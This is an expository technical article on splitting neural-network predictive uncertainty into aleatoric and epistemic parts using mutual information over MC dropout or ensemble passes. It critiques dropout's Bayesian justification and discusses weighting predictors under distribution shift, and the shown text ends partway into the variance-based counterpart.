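# Splitting predictive uncertainty with mutual information over stochastic passes, and weighting predictors by it under distribution shift

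## Predictive distributions, entropy and drifting inputs

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome for one particular input to a trained model, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how far a pixel lies from the camera. A common way to estimate it for neural networks is to run one network several times on the same input, with some source of randomness left on, and compare the results. Each run is called a stochastic pass. The more the passes disagree, the more the prediction depends on details that training did not settle. Researchers measure this disagreement with mutual information, a quantity from information theory, and usually read a high value as a sign that the network has not learned enough about inputs of that kind.

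That reading suggests a way to combine predictors, which are trained models that return a probability for each class, or a mean and variance for a numeric target. The data they receive in use tend to drift away from their training data, and this harms some predictors more than others. A system that combines several could therefore give less influence to those with high mutual information. This approach rests on several assumptions, and stating them requires defining some terms first.

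### Probability vectors and entropy

A classifier computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The result is a probability vector, which has one positive number per class and sums to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Shannon entropy condenses such a vector into one number for how spread out it is:

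H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), with the sum running over the classes c.

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A two-class prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two classes. A prediction of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199, and a prediction of 1 has zero. The cat, dog and fox vector has an entropy of 0.832. Because the maximum is the logarithm of the number of classes, the same value can mean different things. An entropy of 0.693 is complete uncertainty between two classes, but with ten classes, where the maximum is 2.303, it is the entropy of an even split between just two of them.

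*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) uses decision theory to justify entropy as a measure of spread. Suppose a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred (the log loss). Their best policy is to report what they actually believe, and their expected loss is then exactly the entropy of those beliefs. A forecast of 0.95 has a loss of 0.051 nats when it is right and 2.996 when it is wrong, which averages 0.199 if it is right 95 times in 100. If the outcome is a number and the loss is squared error, the same argument gives the variance.

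That calculation holds only if the predicted probabilities match how often the predictor is right. A predictor that outputs 0.95 and is right only half the time has an average log loss of 1.52 nats, yet its entropy is still 0.199, because entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates such failures with two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" (83%) and "stone wall" (88%). Confident mistakes like these are a reason to want a second signal besides the entropy of a single output.

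### Two coins

One coin has been tossed many thousands of times and found fair. Another is untested and might favour either side by any amount. We should assign heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of either coin, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. A few hundred tosses of the second coin would let us estimate its bias fairly well, but we would learn nothing from more tosses of the first. The uncertainty about the first coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome itself. The second coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing its bias.

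Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this contrast to make the point that the two coins can't be told apart after averaging over their possible biases, because the average is 1/2 for both. The whole method depends on this point. The forecasts before averaging do differ: they are all 0.5 for the coin known to be fair, but might be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 for the unknown coin. Stochastic passes are an attempt to get such a list of forecasts from a neural network.

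Somebody who must decide immediately may not care where the uncertainty comes from, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge, but the source matters more to somebody who can postpone the decision or collect data. It also seems to matter when combining predictors. Noise in the outcome affects every predictor that receives the same input, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another, but one predictor may well have learned something that another has not.

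### How the terms reached deep learning

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin for dice and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge, and engineers used both terms well before machine learning adopted them. In the 1990s a US committee on earthquake hazard based its method on separating the two kinds of uncertainty. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the panel that reviewed the committee's report expressed doubts about this separation. If a model scatters future earthquakes at random over a region, much of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If the model instead contains individual faults with unknown positions, much of the same uncertainty counts as epistemic, although the total hardly changes. The panel also gave the example of a coin toss, where the uncertainty changes from aleatoric to epistemic once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, but a rational bettor should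 offer the same odds before and after.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, defined the two kinds of uncertainty by this dependence on the model. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise, so the label is a property of the analysis rather than of the world. They still thought the distinction was useful because it shows where more effort could reduce uncertainty.

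Bickford Smith and colleagues find the terms in machine learning papers from 2012 and 2014, and date their popularity to work by Yarin Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017. One of those papers, Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that "can be explained away given enough data". Kendall and Gal estimated it from 50 passes with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey then organised the field's methods around the same two terms, but repeated the warning that a change of setting can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. According to Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), Kendall and Gal's description is now the field's most-cited definition of epistemic uncertainty, and it is inconsistent with mutual information,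 the field's standard measure.

In an early experiment on unfamiliar inputs, Kendall and Gal trained a network to label every pixel in road scenes and then gave it photographs of rooms. Their epistemic measure, the variance of the raw scores across passes, rose almost ninefold, from 0.00136 on road scenes to 0.0118 on rooms. With a second network, which estimated depth, changing the dataset raised the epistemic variance from 2.78 to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance changed little, from 0.485 to 0.461. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases on data unlike the training set but aleatoric uncertainty does not.

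The depth figures fit that conclusion. The road-scene figures fit only half of it, because the aleatoric entropy also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264. This rise is plausible because a network has to learn its noise estimate from data. Li makes the same point about wind loads on a building in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The gusts are random, but the engineer's model of them comes from historical records and improves as the records grow. A network trained on streets has no data on rooms, so its noise estimate for a room is an extrapolation.

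### Covariate, label and concept shift

Swapping streets for rooms is an abrupt case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Drift is a shift that grows over time. The joint distribution p(x, y) of input x and outcome y factors as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example of each kind.

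Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the relation p(y|x). For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may later be given cartoons, which look different but have the same correct labels. The textbook's writers encountered a more serious case at a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but differences in age, diet and hormone levels would have been enough to separate them regardless of the disease, and those differences would not have separated sick from healthy among real patients.

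Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. This can greatly change the correct prediction for a given patient. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If 1% of people have the disease, someone with the symptom has about a 7% probability of having it. If 10% of people have the disease, that probability is 47%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which calls this prior probability shift, lists p(y|x) among the distributions it changes.

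In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, so p(y|x) changes even if the inputs stay the same. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a label that is correct in one state is wrong in another.

These differences matter for any uncertainty estimate that comes from stochastic passes, because once training ends, the distribution of a network's passes depends only on the input. A shift can therefore change the average mutual information only by changing which inputs arrive. Cartoons may well make the passes disagree, while a spreading disease mostly brings more inputs of a familiar sort. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which every "cat" label becomes "dog" and the pictures stay the same. Nothing in the inputs reveals this change, so the passes would agree as much as before, on answers that are now wrong. Hüllermeier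 and Waegeman use the coin example to make a related point. If somebody may swap the coin between tosses, past tosses no longer support an estimate of how little one knows about its bias.

Real drift is usually milder. Traffic camera lenses wear and the images gradually degrade, or a shop's recommender keeps offering Santa hats in January. A classical remedy for covariate shift weights each training example by how much more likely its input is in use than in training, then refits the model. It needs a sample of the new inputs, and it fails for inputs that could not have appeared in training, because their weights would be infinite. Weighting predictors by their uncertainty works on the outputs, one input at a time, and needs neither retraining nor a sample collected in advance. However, these weights need a separate justification because, unlike the classical ones, they don't follow from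 an identity in probability theory.

### The argument for weighting by mutual information

The argument has five premises.

1. Stochastic passes behave like draws from the models that the training data allow. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same data, much as many biases fit a short run of tosses. Kendall and Gal interpret dropout passes as approximate samples from among those settings.

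2. Mutual information measures how far those draws disagree. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single passes, which makes it zero when all passes return the same vector.

3. Disagreement reflects missing knowledge, not noise. If the outcome is a fair coin toss and the network has learned as much, every pass should return 0.5, and there is nothing to disagree about. Young contests this premise for separately trained networks, with a proof that their disagreement can vanish while real ignorance remains.

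4. Disagreement rises where drift raises error. The experiment with roads and rooms supports the first half only. Kendall and Gal reported uncertainty for the unfamiliar photographs but no accuracy, so their figures cannot show whether the two moved together.

5. Giving such predictors less weight lowers the error of the whole. For this, some other predictor in the combination has to do better on the same inputs. If all of them fail together, the weights only move influence from one wrong answer to another.

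Some of the premises can hold without the others. The third could be false and the fifth still true, because if mutual information picks up noise as well as ignorance, but predictors with high values make more mistakes, trusting those predictors less will still help. Kendall and Gal's results give some reason to take this possibility seriously. When they discarded the least certain pixels first, precision improved in much the same way whether they ranked the pixels by epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. A weighting scheme that works is therefore good evidence for the fifth premise but rather weak evidence for the third. The first three premises could also all hold and the scheme still fail under pure concept shift, where error rises but disagreement does not.

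## What dropout and other stochastic passes sample from

Under Premise 1, stochastic passes are draws from the models consistent with the training data. Whether this holds depends on where the randomness comes from. Dropout is a popular source, and there is a mathematical argument that its passes are roughly such draws.

### How MC dropout works

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples. During training, a dropout layer draws a random mask for each input, with one entry per unit. Each entry is zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and one otherwise. The layer multiplies the units' outputs by the mask and usually divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to compensate for those set to zero. Suppose four units output 4, 2, 6 and 1 and the rate is 0.5. If the mask keeps the first and third units, the next layer receives 8, 0, 12 and 0.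 With this scaling, each unit's multiplier has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p), as *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives. The variance is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

Standard practice switches dropout off after training, so that the network gives one fixed prediction per input. MC dropout leaves it on:

1. Draw a fresh mask for every dropout layer.
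2. Run the input through the units that survive and record the output.
3. Repeat until there are T outputs.
4. Average the outputs to get the prediction, and keep the separate outputs to measure how much they disagree.

The trained weights don't change, so the method works on any network that already has dropout layers. It needs T runs per input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, note that the runs can happen in parallel and so take no longer than one, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that small devices may lack the hardware for that. If only the last layers have dropout, the earlier ones produce the same result every time, so they need to run only once.

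Gal and Ghahramani's theory puts dropout before every layer of weights, but practice varies. Adding it after each fully connected layer is common, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023). *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) compared four placements on traffic images and found that the best one depended on the task and the type of shift. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that a network that drops its inputs, however deep it is, can't have low variance at two points where its average predictions differ a lot. With a single input, this is because the passes that drop it return the same range of outputs at both points.

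### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts from a prior distribution over its weights ω and updates it on the training data. The result, the posterior p(ω | data), favours weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The prediction averages over all of them:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω.

Draws from the posterior are just what premise 1 asks for, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference substitutes a simpler distribution q(ω), the member of some fixed family that comes closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Finding the closest q amounts to minimising

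−∫ q(ω) log p(data | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)).

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data, and the second when q stays near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani argued that ordinary dropout training already approximately minimises this quantity. Their q is the distribution that dropout produces by setting random columns of a trained weight matrix M to zero. The fit term averages over all possible masks, and one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of that average. With this estimate, the fit term is the usual training loss with dropout switched on. The KL term is roughly a constant times the sum of the squared entries of M, which is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. On this reading, T stochastic passes are T draws from q.

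Handling the KL term requires the stronger assumptions. A distribution that puts probability on exact values such as zero has infinite KL divergence from a smooth prior, so in their appendix Gal and Ghahramani instead draw each row of weights from a mixture of two very narrow Gaussians, one centred on the trained values and the other on zero. They suggest a width of around 10⁻³³, which a computer in effect rounds to zero, and treat the large term this creates as a constant. They also assume a normal prior and a large number of hidden units. Strictly, the posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that a network with random weights approximates.

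The derivation also ties the strength of the weight decay, λ, to the number of training examples, N:

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nτ),

where l sets the width of the prior and 1/τ is the variance of the noise. For a fixed prior and noise level, then, the penalty has to weaken as data accumulate.

Even if we accept all this, the argument shows only that training searches for the best q within the dropout family. It gives no reason to think that the family contains anything close to the posterior, and the main objections start from this limitation.

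### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

More data should make a network's stochastic passes agree more closely, just as more tosses reduce uncertainty about a coin's bias. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout passes need not converge as the data grows. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) corrects and extends his example, a linear network that estimates an average and takes only a few lines of algebra to analyze when it has a single weight.

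The network has one weight w and no varying input. A pass returns w/(1 − p) if the weight survives and 0 if it doesn't. The training data are n numbers with mean ȳ. Averaged over the data and the masks, the squared error is

(variance of the data) + (ȳ − w)² + w² p/(1 − p).

The minimum is at w = (1 − p)ȳ, so a surviving pass returns ȳ. The standard deviation across passes is |ȳ|√(p(1 − p)).

Suppose a single weight estimates a mean of 10 and the dropout rate is 0.1. Nine passes in ten return 10 and the rest return 0, so the standard deviation is 3. The formula does not contain n, the number of observations, so the spread is the same after ten observations as after ten million. By contrast, exact Bayesian inference with a flat prior and noise of standard deviation 1 gives an uncertainty about the mean of 1/√n, which is 0.32 after ten observations and 0.01 after ten thousand. Raising the dropout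 rate to 0.5 increases the spread from 3 to 5. At the original rate, subtracting 9 from every observation reduces the spread from 3 to 0.3, although it should not change the uncertainty about the mean. If a hundred weights share the estimate, the spread is only 0.33 because the effects of their separate masks partly cancel, but it still doesn't depend on n.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any architecture, the spread of the passes need not shrink as data are added. If every training example appears a thousand times instead of once, the average loss is unchanged, and so is the distribution of the passes. They concede that the result is "somewhat contrived". New data are rarely exact copies, and in a nonlinear network they can change the weights in ways that reduce the spread.

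The formula for λ requires the penalty on the weights to weaken as the data grows, a condition Foong and colleagues note. Meeting it would not fix the problem in the one-weight example, because a weaker penalty allows a larger weight and therefore a slightly larger spread.

A better reply is to learn the dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed rate is a defect. They restore the entropy of the mask to the objective, a term the original derivation could omit because the rate was fixed. This term pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence falls as 1/N, where N is the number of data points, so with enough data the fit term can lower the rate. They also replace the on/off mask with a smooth approximation so that ordinary gradient training can adjust the rate. They tested this on networks with three layers of 1,024 units, trained to fit a noisy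 straight line. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too.

Learning the dropout rate moves the uncertainty in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. In the one-weight example, with a nearly flat prior and a noise variance of 1, the best rate is 1/(1 + exp(nȳ²/2)). If ȳ = 10, this rate is practically zero after one observation, when the exact uncertainty is still 1. Osband and colleagues point out that, in general, learned rates come with no guarantee about the error relative to exact inference.

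Many users still choose the dropout rate by hand, based on accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a grid search found the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, and the astronomers chose 12.5%. In the one-weight example, raising the rate from 8% to 18% increases the standard deviation by about 40%. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) reports that the uncertainty estimates of two trained networks agree less as the difference between their dropout rates grows. Architecture also affects the estimates. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) applied MC dropout to two networks that classify pictures of clothing, and the more accurate network was more overconfident.

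This is a problem when weighting several predictors by how much each one's stochastic passes disagree. A predictor could lose influence because its designer chose a higher dropout rate, even if it has learned as much as the others. Comparing one network's disagreement on different inputs is safer because the dropout rate stays the same.

### Whether the draws resemble the posterior

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. If each of P weights can be on or off, dropout can produce at most 2^P different networks. They illustrated this with a curve built from ten smooth bumps of known height. Dropout gave 1,024 candidate curves, none of which was the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was therefore infinite, compared with 3.2 for a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent and 0.84 for the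 best Gaussian that allows correlations.

An ensemble of five networks would also get an infinite score, because it puts all its probability on five points, but its predictions could still be useful. The location of dropout's 1,024 curves is a more serious problem. Each curve comes from setting some heights in a single fitted set to zero, so the data determine that set and nothing else about the scatter. The resulting distribution has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different model, with an on/off switch attached to every weight. Under this reading, dropout samples the switches from their prior and never updates them on the data. Osband's example is a special case of this.

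Foong and colleagues found a failure that bears more directly on drift. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones through. With dropout on the hidden units but not the inputs, the variance of the output is

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b),

where aᵢ(x) is the signal into unit i, wᵢ is that unit's output weight and b is a constant offset. Each aᵢ is a straight-line function of x, so each term in the sum is flat at zero on one side and rises like a parabola on the other. Such curves are convex, and so is their sum. The variance between two points can therefore never exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends. Suppose an engineer trains a model of a building's heating on data from January and July. If its passes agree at both temperatures, they have to agree in April as well, although the model has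 never seen April weather.

Exact inference does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, on the same kind of network, and the predictive uncertainty rose clearly in the gap between two clusters of data.

Foong and colleagues prove that greater depth removes the limitation in theory, since dropout with two hidden layers can represent any continuous mean and variance on a bounded region. In their experiments, though, training didn't find such solutions. Dropout networks often understated the standard deviation in the gap by about a factor of ten, and adding layers did not help. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a three-layer network that did show considerable uncertainty in a gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. That network used independent Gaussian weights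 rather than dropout, so the result is only indirect support for dropout.

Choosing training data by dropout variance can therefore be much worse than choosing it at random. Foong and colleagues used several models to select training examples from a naval engineering dataset, always adding the point with the highest variance. After 50 additions, the one-layer dropout network had a test error of 0.69, against 0.22 with random points. A Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible, had an error of 0.04, against 0.12 with random points. With three layers, dropout did slightly better than random selection, 0.38 against 0.43. They deliberately picked a dataset on which the approach was already known to fail. Still, inputs that drift into a gap in the training data are an ordinary kind of covariate shift, and small dropout networks may not show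 higher uncertainty on them.

### Other sources of passes and what they cost

A deep ensemble samples from the solutions that training reaches from different random starts. These solutions need not match the posterior either, and Young's proof that their disagreement can vanish applies here. But each member is fit to the data separately, and their spread doesn't depend on a dropout rate. Osband and colleagues bring ensembles closer to Bayesian inference by adding a fixed random network to each member and training the rest of the member on a noisy copy of the data. They prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, the members are then exact draws from the posterior. In the one-weight example, their spread would shrink as 1/√n.

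In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member has two vectors of its own, one to rescale the layer's inputs and one to rescale its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 weights, compared with a million in a deep ensemble. The input vector multiplies the layer's inputs just as a dropout mask would, but its values are learned, while a dropout mask remains random after training.

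The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and puts a Gaussian around its weights, wide in the directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. The Gaussian tends to narrow with more data, because the loss summed over all examples usually gets steeper as examples accumulate. A full covariance matrix for P weights has about P² entries, so large networks need cruder versions.

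A variational network learns q directly. The usual choice, called mean-field, gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent. This doubles the number of parameters, and Gal and Ghahramani say such networks take longer to train. Ignoring correlations between weights tends to make the uncertainty too small. Foong and colleagues prove that one-layer mean-field networks have a limitation in gaps between data similar to dropout's.

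| Source | What differs between passes | Training | Storage | Prediction for one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Which units are off | One ordinary run | One network | T runs, or T runs of the last layers |
| Deep ensemble | The whole network | K runs | K networks | K runs |
| BatchEnsemble | Trained scaling vectors | One run with K members | Slightly more than one network | One batched run with K members |
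| Laplace | Weights drawn around the trained values | One ordinary run, then a curvature estimate | One network and a covariance matrix | T runs, or a formula in the linearised version |
| Mean-field variational | Every weight, independently | One slower run | Two numbers per weight | T runs |

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble, deep ensembles and MC dropout on tabular and time series data. BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles with far fewer parameters and less computing time, and both gave better uncertainty estimates than MC dropout overall.

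Their breakdown of the variance on familiar data is more relevant to premise 1. On California housing data, the epistemic part was 0.013 for dropout and 0.001 for each of the two ensembles, while the aleatoric part was about the same for all three methods (0.010 to 0.012). On a diabetes dataset, the epistemic part was 0.027 for dropout and at most 0.001 for the ensembles. So dropout attributed about half of the uncertainty to ignorance, while the ensembles attributed almost none to it. The true figure is unknown, and the ensembles' estimates may well be too low. But a large spread on familiar inputs is what we would expect from Osband's argument when the dropout rate is fixed. It also makes any rise on unfamiliar inputs harder to see.

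The ranking of BatchEnsemble is less settled. Blørstad and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Zamyatin and colleagues, in which it did worse than deep ensembles at classifying images. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a linearised Laplace approximation represented uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data far better than mean-field networks did, but was harder to scale to large networks.

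## Splitting predictive entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part

Let p₁ to p_T be the probability vectors from T passes on one input, and p̄ their average. Mutual information (MI) is the total entropy, H(p̄), minus the expected entropy, which is the average of the T separate entropies. Rearranging gives

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ H(pₜ) + MI.

The first term on the right is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. So far, the second term is defined only as the predictive entropy minus the first, but it can also be interpreted directly.

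### Deriving the identity

Suppose we pick one of the T passes at random and then draw a class from its probabilities. The entropy of a two-step draw is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second step given the first. Picking one pass out of T has entropy ln T, so the pair of pass and class has entropy

ln T + (1/T) Σ H(pₜ).

We can also take the pair in the other order. Somebody who sees only the class sees a draw from p̄, which has entropy H(p̄). They remain partly uncertain about which pass produced it. If R is the average entropy of that remaining uncertainty, the pair has entropy H(p̄) + R. The two expressions must be equal, so

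H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ H(pₜ) + (ln T − R).

The bracket is the mutual information between the class and the pass. Our uncertainty about the pass is ln T before we see the class and R on average afterwards, so the bracket is how much we expect to learn about the pass from seeing the class. If all passes return the same vector, the class doesn't help identify the pass, so R equals ln T and the MI is zero.

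MI can't be negative, because entropy is concave. Each class contributes −p ln p to the entropy. The second derivative of this function, −1/p, is always negative, so the curve lies above any straight line between two of its points. Suppose two passes give a class probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The contributions are 0.322 and 0.306, which average 0.314, but the contribution at the average probability of 0.4 is 0.367, a gap of 0.052. The other class, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, has a gap of 0.034, and the two gaps add up to an MI of 0.086. Jensen's inequality extends the argument to any number of passes. Since the curve has no straight stretches, MI is zero only when all the passes give the same probabilities.

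The identity also gives upper bounds on MI. R can't be negative, so MI is at most ln T. Expected entropy can't be negative either, so MI is at most the total entropy, which is at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the MI can't exceed the total entropy. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network confidently give a wrong answer. An attack that raises the probability of the wrong class lowers the total entropy, and so limits how high the MI can be. If the averaged prediction is 0.95 for one of two classes, the total entropy is 0.199, and the MI reaches that value only if 95% of the passes give that class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. A weighting scheme based on MI therefore can't give a low weight to a predictor whose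 averaged prediction is confidently wrong, unless it counts even a small MI as high.

### Estimators and common mistakes

The calculation takes a few lines. Here `P[t][c]` is the probability of class c on pass t.

```
entropy(p):
    return -sum over c of p[c] * ln(p[c])    # count 0 * ln(0) as 0

split(P):
    mean     = average of P[t] over all t    # average probabilities first
    total    = entropy(mean)
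    expected = average of entropy(P[t]) over all t
    MI       = total - expected
    return total, expected, max(MI, 0)
```

The last line only removes tiny negative values that come from rounding.

The usual mistake is to compute total entropy by averaging the entropies of the passes. That average is the expected entropy, so subtracting the expected entropy from it gives an MI of zero for every input, however much the passes disagree.

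Averaging the raw scores before the softmax is another, less obvious mistake. Suppose two passes give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5. The average probability is 0.745, with a total entropy of 0.568. The expected entropy is 0.375, so the MI is 0.193. If we average the raw scores first, the softmax gives the class 0.909, which has an entropy of only 0.306. Subtracting 0.375 gives −0.069, but mutual information cannot be negative. A clearly negative value is therefore a sign of a bug and is worth investigating before setting negative values to zero.

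### Worked examples

These are three inputs to a two-class network, with four passes each:

| Input | Probability of the first class | Total entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.562 | 0.527 | 0.035 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, so their total entropy is the same. For A, every pass returns an even split, as it should for a coin known to be fair. For B, every pass is nearly certain, but half of them favor one outcome and half the other, so almost all of the entropy is MI.

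Input C is less extreme. Its passes range from 0.6 to 0.9, yet its MI is only 6% of the total entropy. Two-class MI gets close to its maximum of 0.693 only when confident passes contradict each other, so the MI can be small even when the passes differ noticeably.

Units and names vary between papers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (Mohan, Scaife and colleagues, 2022) uses natural logarithms and reports nats, as here, but calls the expected entropy "average entropy". *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) calls it "conditional entropy" and uses base-2 logarithms, which give bits. The MI of input B is 0.637 nats or 0.919 bits, so a threshold copied from one paper to another may need converting.

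### From active learning to uncertainty estimates

The formula came into machine learning as a way to decide which data to label. In active learning, a model is trained on a few labelled examples and then used to choose which others a person should label next. One method, from the 1950s, is to pick the input whose label is expected to most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. This is hard to compute directly, because the model may have very many parameters and the posterior has to be updated for every possible label of every candidate input. With 1,000 candidates and ten classes, that means 10,000 updates.

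Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters from observing the label equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the parameters. The second quantity is the total entropy of the prediction minus its expected entropy given the parameters, and computing it requires only the current posterior and entropies over a handful of classes. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it selects inputs on which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions. Many later papers call MI the BALD score.

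We can check the symmetry with input B. If we treat its two kinds of pass as equally probable hypotheses, our uncertainty about which is right is 0.693. Whichever label we then observe, one hypothesis has a probability of 99%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.056. The reduction is 0.637, which matches the MI in the table. For input A, all passes predict the label equally well, so observing it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about which pass is right.

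Houlsby and colleagues compared their criterion with the older maximum entropy sampling, which uses total entropy alone. The older method was designed for numerical outputs with the same amount of noise everywhere. The expected entropy is then the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. In classification the noise varies, and selecting by total entropy can repeatedly pick inputs near the boundary between classes or where labels are inherently noisy.

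In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) applied BALD to deep networks, using T dropout passes in place of draws from the exact posterior. This gives the estimator in the pseudocode. They point out that as T grows, the estimate converges to the MI under the dropout distribution, which only approximates the MI under the posterior. Running more passes therefore doesn't correct the ways dropout misrepresents the posterior, such as a spread that depends on the dropout rate.

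The experiment started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and added ten at a time. Selecting images by MI took 335 labels to reach a 5% test error, and selecting at random took 835. Selecting by total entropy took 355, so subtracting the expected entropy saved only 20 labels. The best criterion, at 295 labels, was one minus the highest averaged probability, which doesn't split the uncertainty. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using uncertainty to choose which images to label, but weak evidence for splitting it.

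The split made more difference in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), which used deliberately complicated noise. It used Bayesian neural networks with an extra random input to represent noise, and labelled the three terms total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On a wavy curve with varying noise, epistemic uncertainty was highest where data were scarce, while total uncertainty did not identify those regions. After 150 rounds of active learning, selecting by MI gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for total entropy (higher is better). On a simulated system with several kinds of noise, the scores were 1.18 for MI and 0.57 for total entropy. On a third problem they were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places.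 An earlier paper on the same networks, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), had already noted that the split arises naturally from active learning.

Smith and Gal then used the dropout estimators to flag suspicious inputs rather than to select training data. They called the first two terms "predictive entropy" and "expected entropy". Wimmer and colleagues observe that this changes the purpose of the formula. BALD measures how much information a label would give about the parameters, whereas later researchers interpret the same number as uncertainty about the outcome. Both interpretations are mathematically valid because mutual information is symmetric, but this doesn't settle whether the number should be called "epistemic uncertainty".

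### The counterpart for numerical outputs

When the output is a number, each pass can return a mean μₜ and a variance σₜ². The law of total variance then gives a similar split, which Depeweg and colleagues set out alongside the entropy version:

total variance = (average of the σₜ²) + (variance of the μₜ).

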